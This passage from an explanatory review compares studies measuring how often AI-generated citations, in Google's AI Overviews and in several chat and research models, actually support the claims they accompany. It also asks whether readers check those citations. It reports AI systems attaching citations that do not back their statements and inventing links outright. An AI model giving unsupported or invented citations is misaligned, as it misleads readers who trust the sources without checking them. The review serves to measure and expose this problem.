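| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | AI Overviews, health questions | A cited page supports the cited statement | HallOumi | 47% (57% corrected) |

The differences in the third column account for much of the spread. Suppose the four-day-week answer gives the 4% and the 1% correctly but swaps the citations, so that the council's figure links to the university's evaluation and the university's figure links to the council's report. Xu and colleagues' method would score the answer 100%, because each figure is on one of the cited pages. Onweller and colleagues' method would score it 0%, because neither figure is on the page its own citation links to. The first score is a good measure of whether the answer matches its sources, and the second of whether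 a reader who clicks a link will find the evidence.

How uncited statements are counted can change the result almost as much. In the health study, the 47.1% leaves out 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. Counting them as failures, as citation recall does, would lower the figure to 33.4% (5,735 of 17,171). The 30–46% from Amani and colleagues, by contrast, may already count some uncited claims as failures.

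The type of question also affects how often citations hold up, even with the same judge. Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation of AI Overviews by Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi. That evaluation found support for 67% of statements, 20 points more than the uncorrected figure for health questions.

The choice of judge usually makes a smaller difference, but it can still change a study's headline result. The difference was 13 points in the health study's sample and about 5 in Jeong's. Using a stronger model as the judge may not solve this. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judge models on factual support and found no statistically significant difference between them.

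Scores also depend on the model being audited. Onweller and colleagues used the same agent, judge and rules for every model, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high as GPT-5 Mini. A single figure for "AI citations" would hide that gap even if every audit used the same method.

### Comparing results over time

The 51.5% from 2023 and the 89% from 2026 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that citations have improved enormously. The first is the share of whole sentences that people judged to be fully supported by their own citations. The second is the share of small claims that a language model judged to be supported, at least vaguely, by any of the cited pages. The drop from 89% in April to 57% in September also doesn't show that AI Overviews got worse.

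Onweller and colleagues provide a few fair comparisons over time, with the same questions, judge and rules, and newer models didn't always do better. Support fell from 58.8% with GPT-5.2 to 47.7% with GPT-5.4, and from 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 54.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, but rose from 51.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 58.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model still chose which claims to make, so a model that attempts more detailed reports may score lower for that reason.

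Amani and colleagues classified links by Rao and colleagues' method and found that 1–2% were invented, compared with 3–13% in the earlier study. The lower rate may reflect progress, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same questions. Amani and colleagues studied everyday chats, which probably also need fewer obscure pages than the research reports in the earlier study.

Agnoli and colleagues have released their code and data, so someone could put the same questions to Google next year and run the same classifier. That person should save the cited pages when collecting the answers, because pages change.

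### Whether readers check citations

Most readers probably don't check citations. Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center report by Chapekis and Lieb that found people are less likely to click on search results when Google shows an AI summary. They also cite it as evidence that users rarely check the summary against its sources.

Xu and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%. The increase in searches without a click suggests that people aren't simply clicking the overview's citations instead. Not clicking can be reasonable, for example when someone only wants a film's release date. The experiment found no improvement in user satisfaction.

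Citations can increase trust even if nobody opens them. Agnoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted a language model's answers more when the answers included citations. In the health study, though, overviews without citations did about as well on the doctors' criteria as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%), so the presence of citations was not a sign of medical quality.

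Source checks may also have little influence on which report people prefer. When Wu and colleagues removed the results of these checks from their evaluator, it still matched people's overall preferences for 69 of 80 pairs of reports. The checks may have changed few of the evaluator's verdicts, or people may have based their preferences on other things.

A quick look at the cited page often isn't enough to verify a citation. With GPT-5.4, Onweller and colleagues found that 93.7% of citations led to a relevant page but only 47.7% supported the claim. A reader who checked only the page's topic would therefore wrongly accept almost half of the citations. Catching these errors requires looking for the specific figure or statement, which takes longer.

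Properly checking even a few citations can expose problems. If 20% of a report's citations don't support their claims, a reader who checks five at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one bad one (1 − 0.8⁵), and checking ten raises that to 89%. If the report will inform a decision, it makes more sense to start with the claims the decision depends on.
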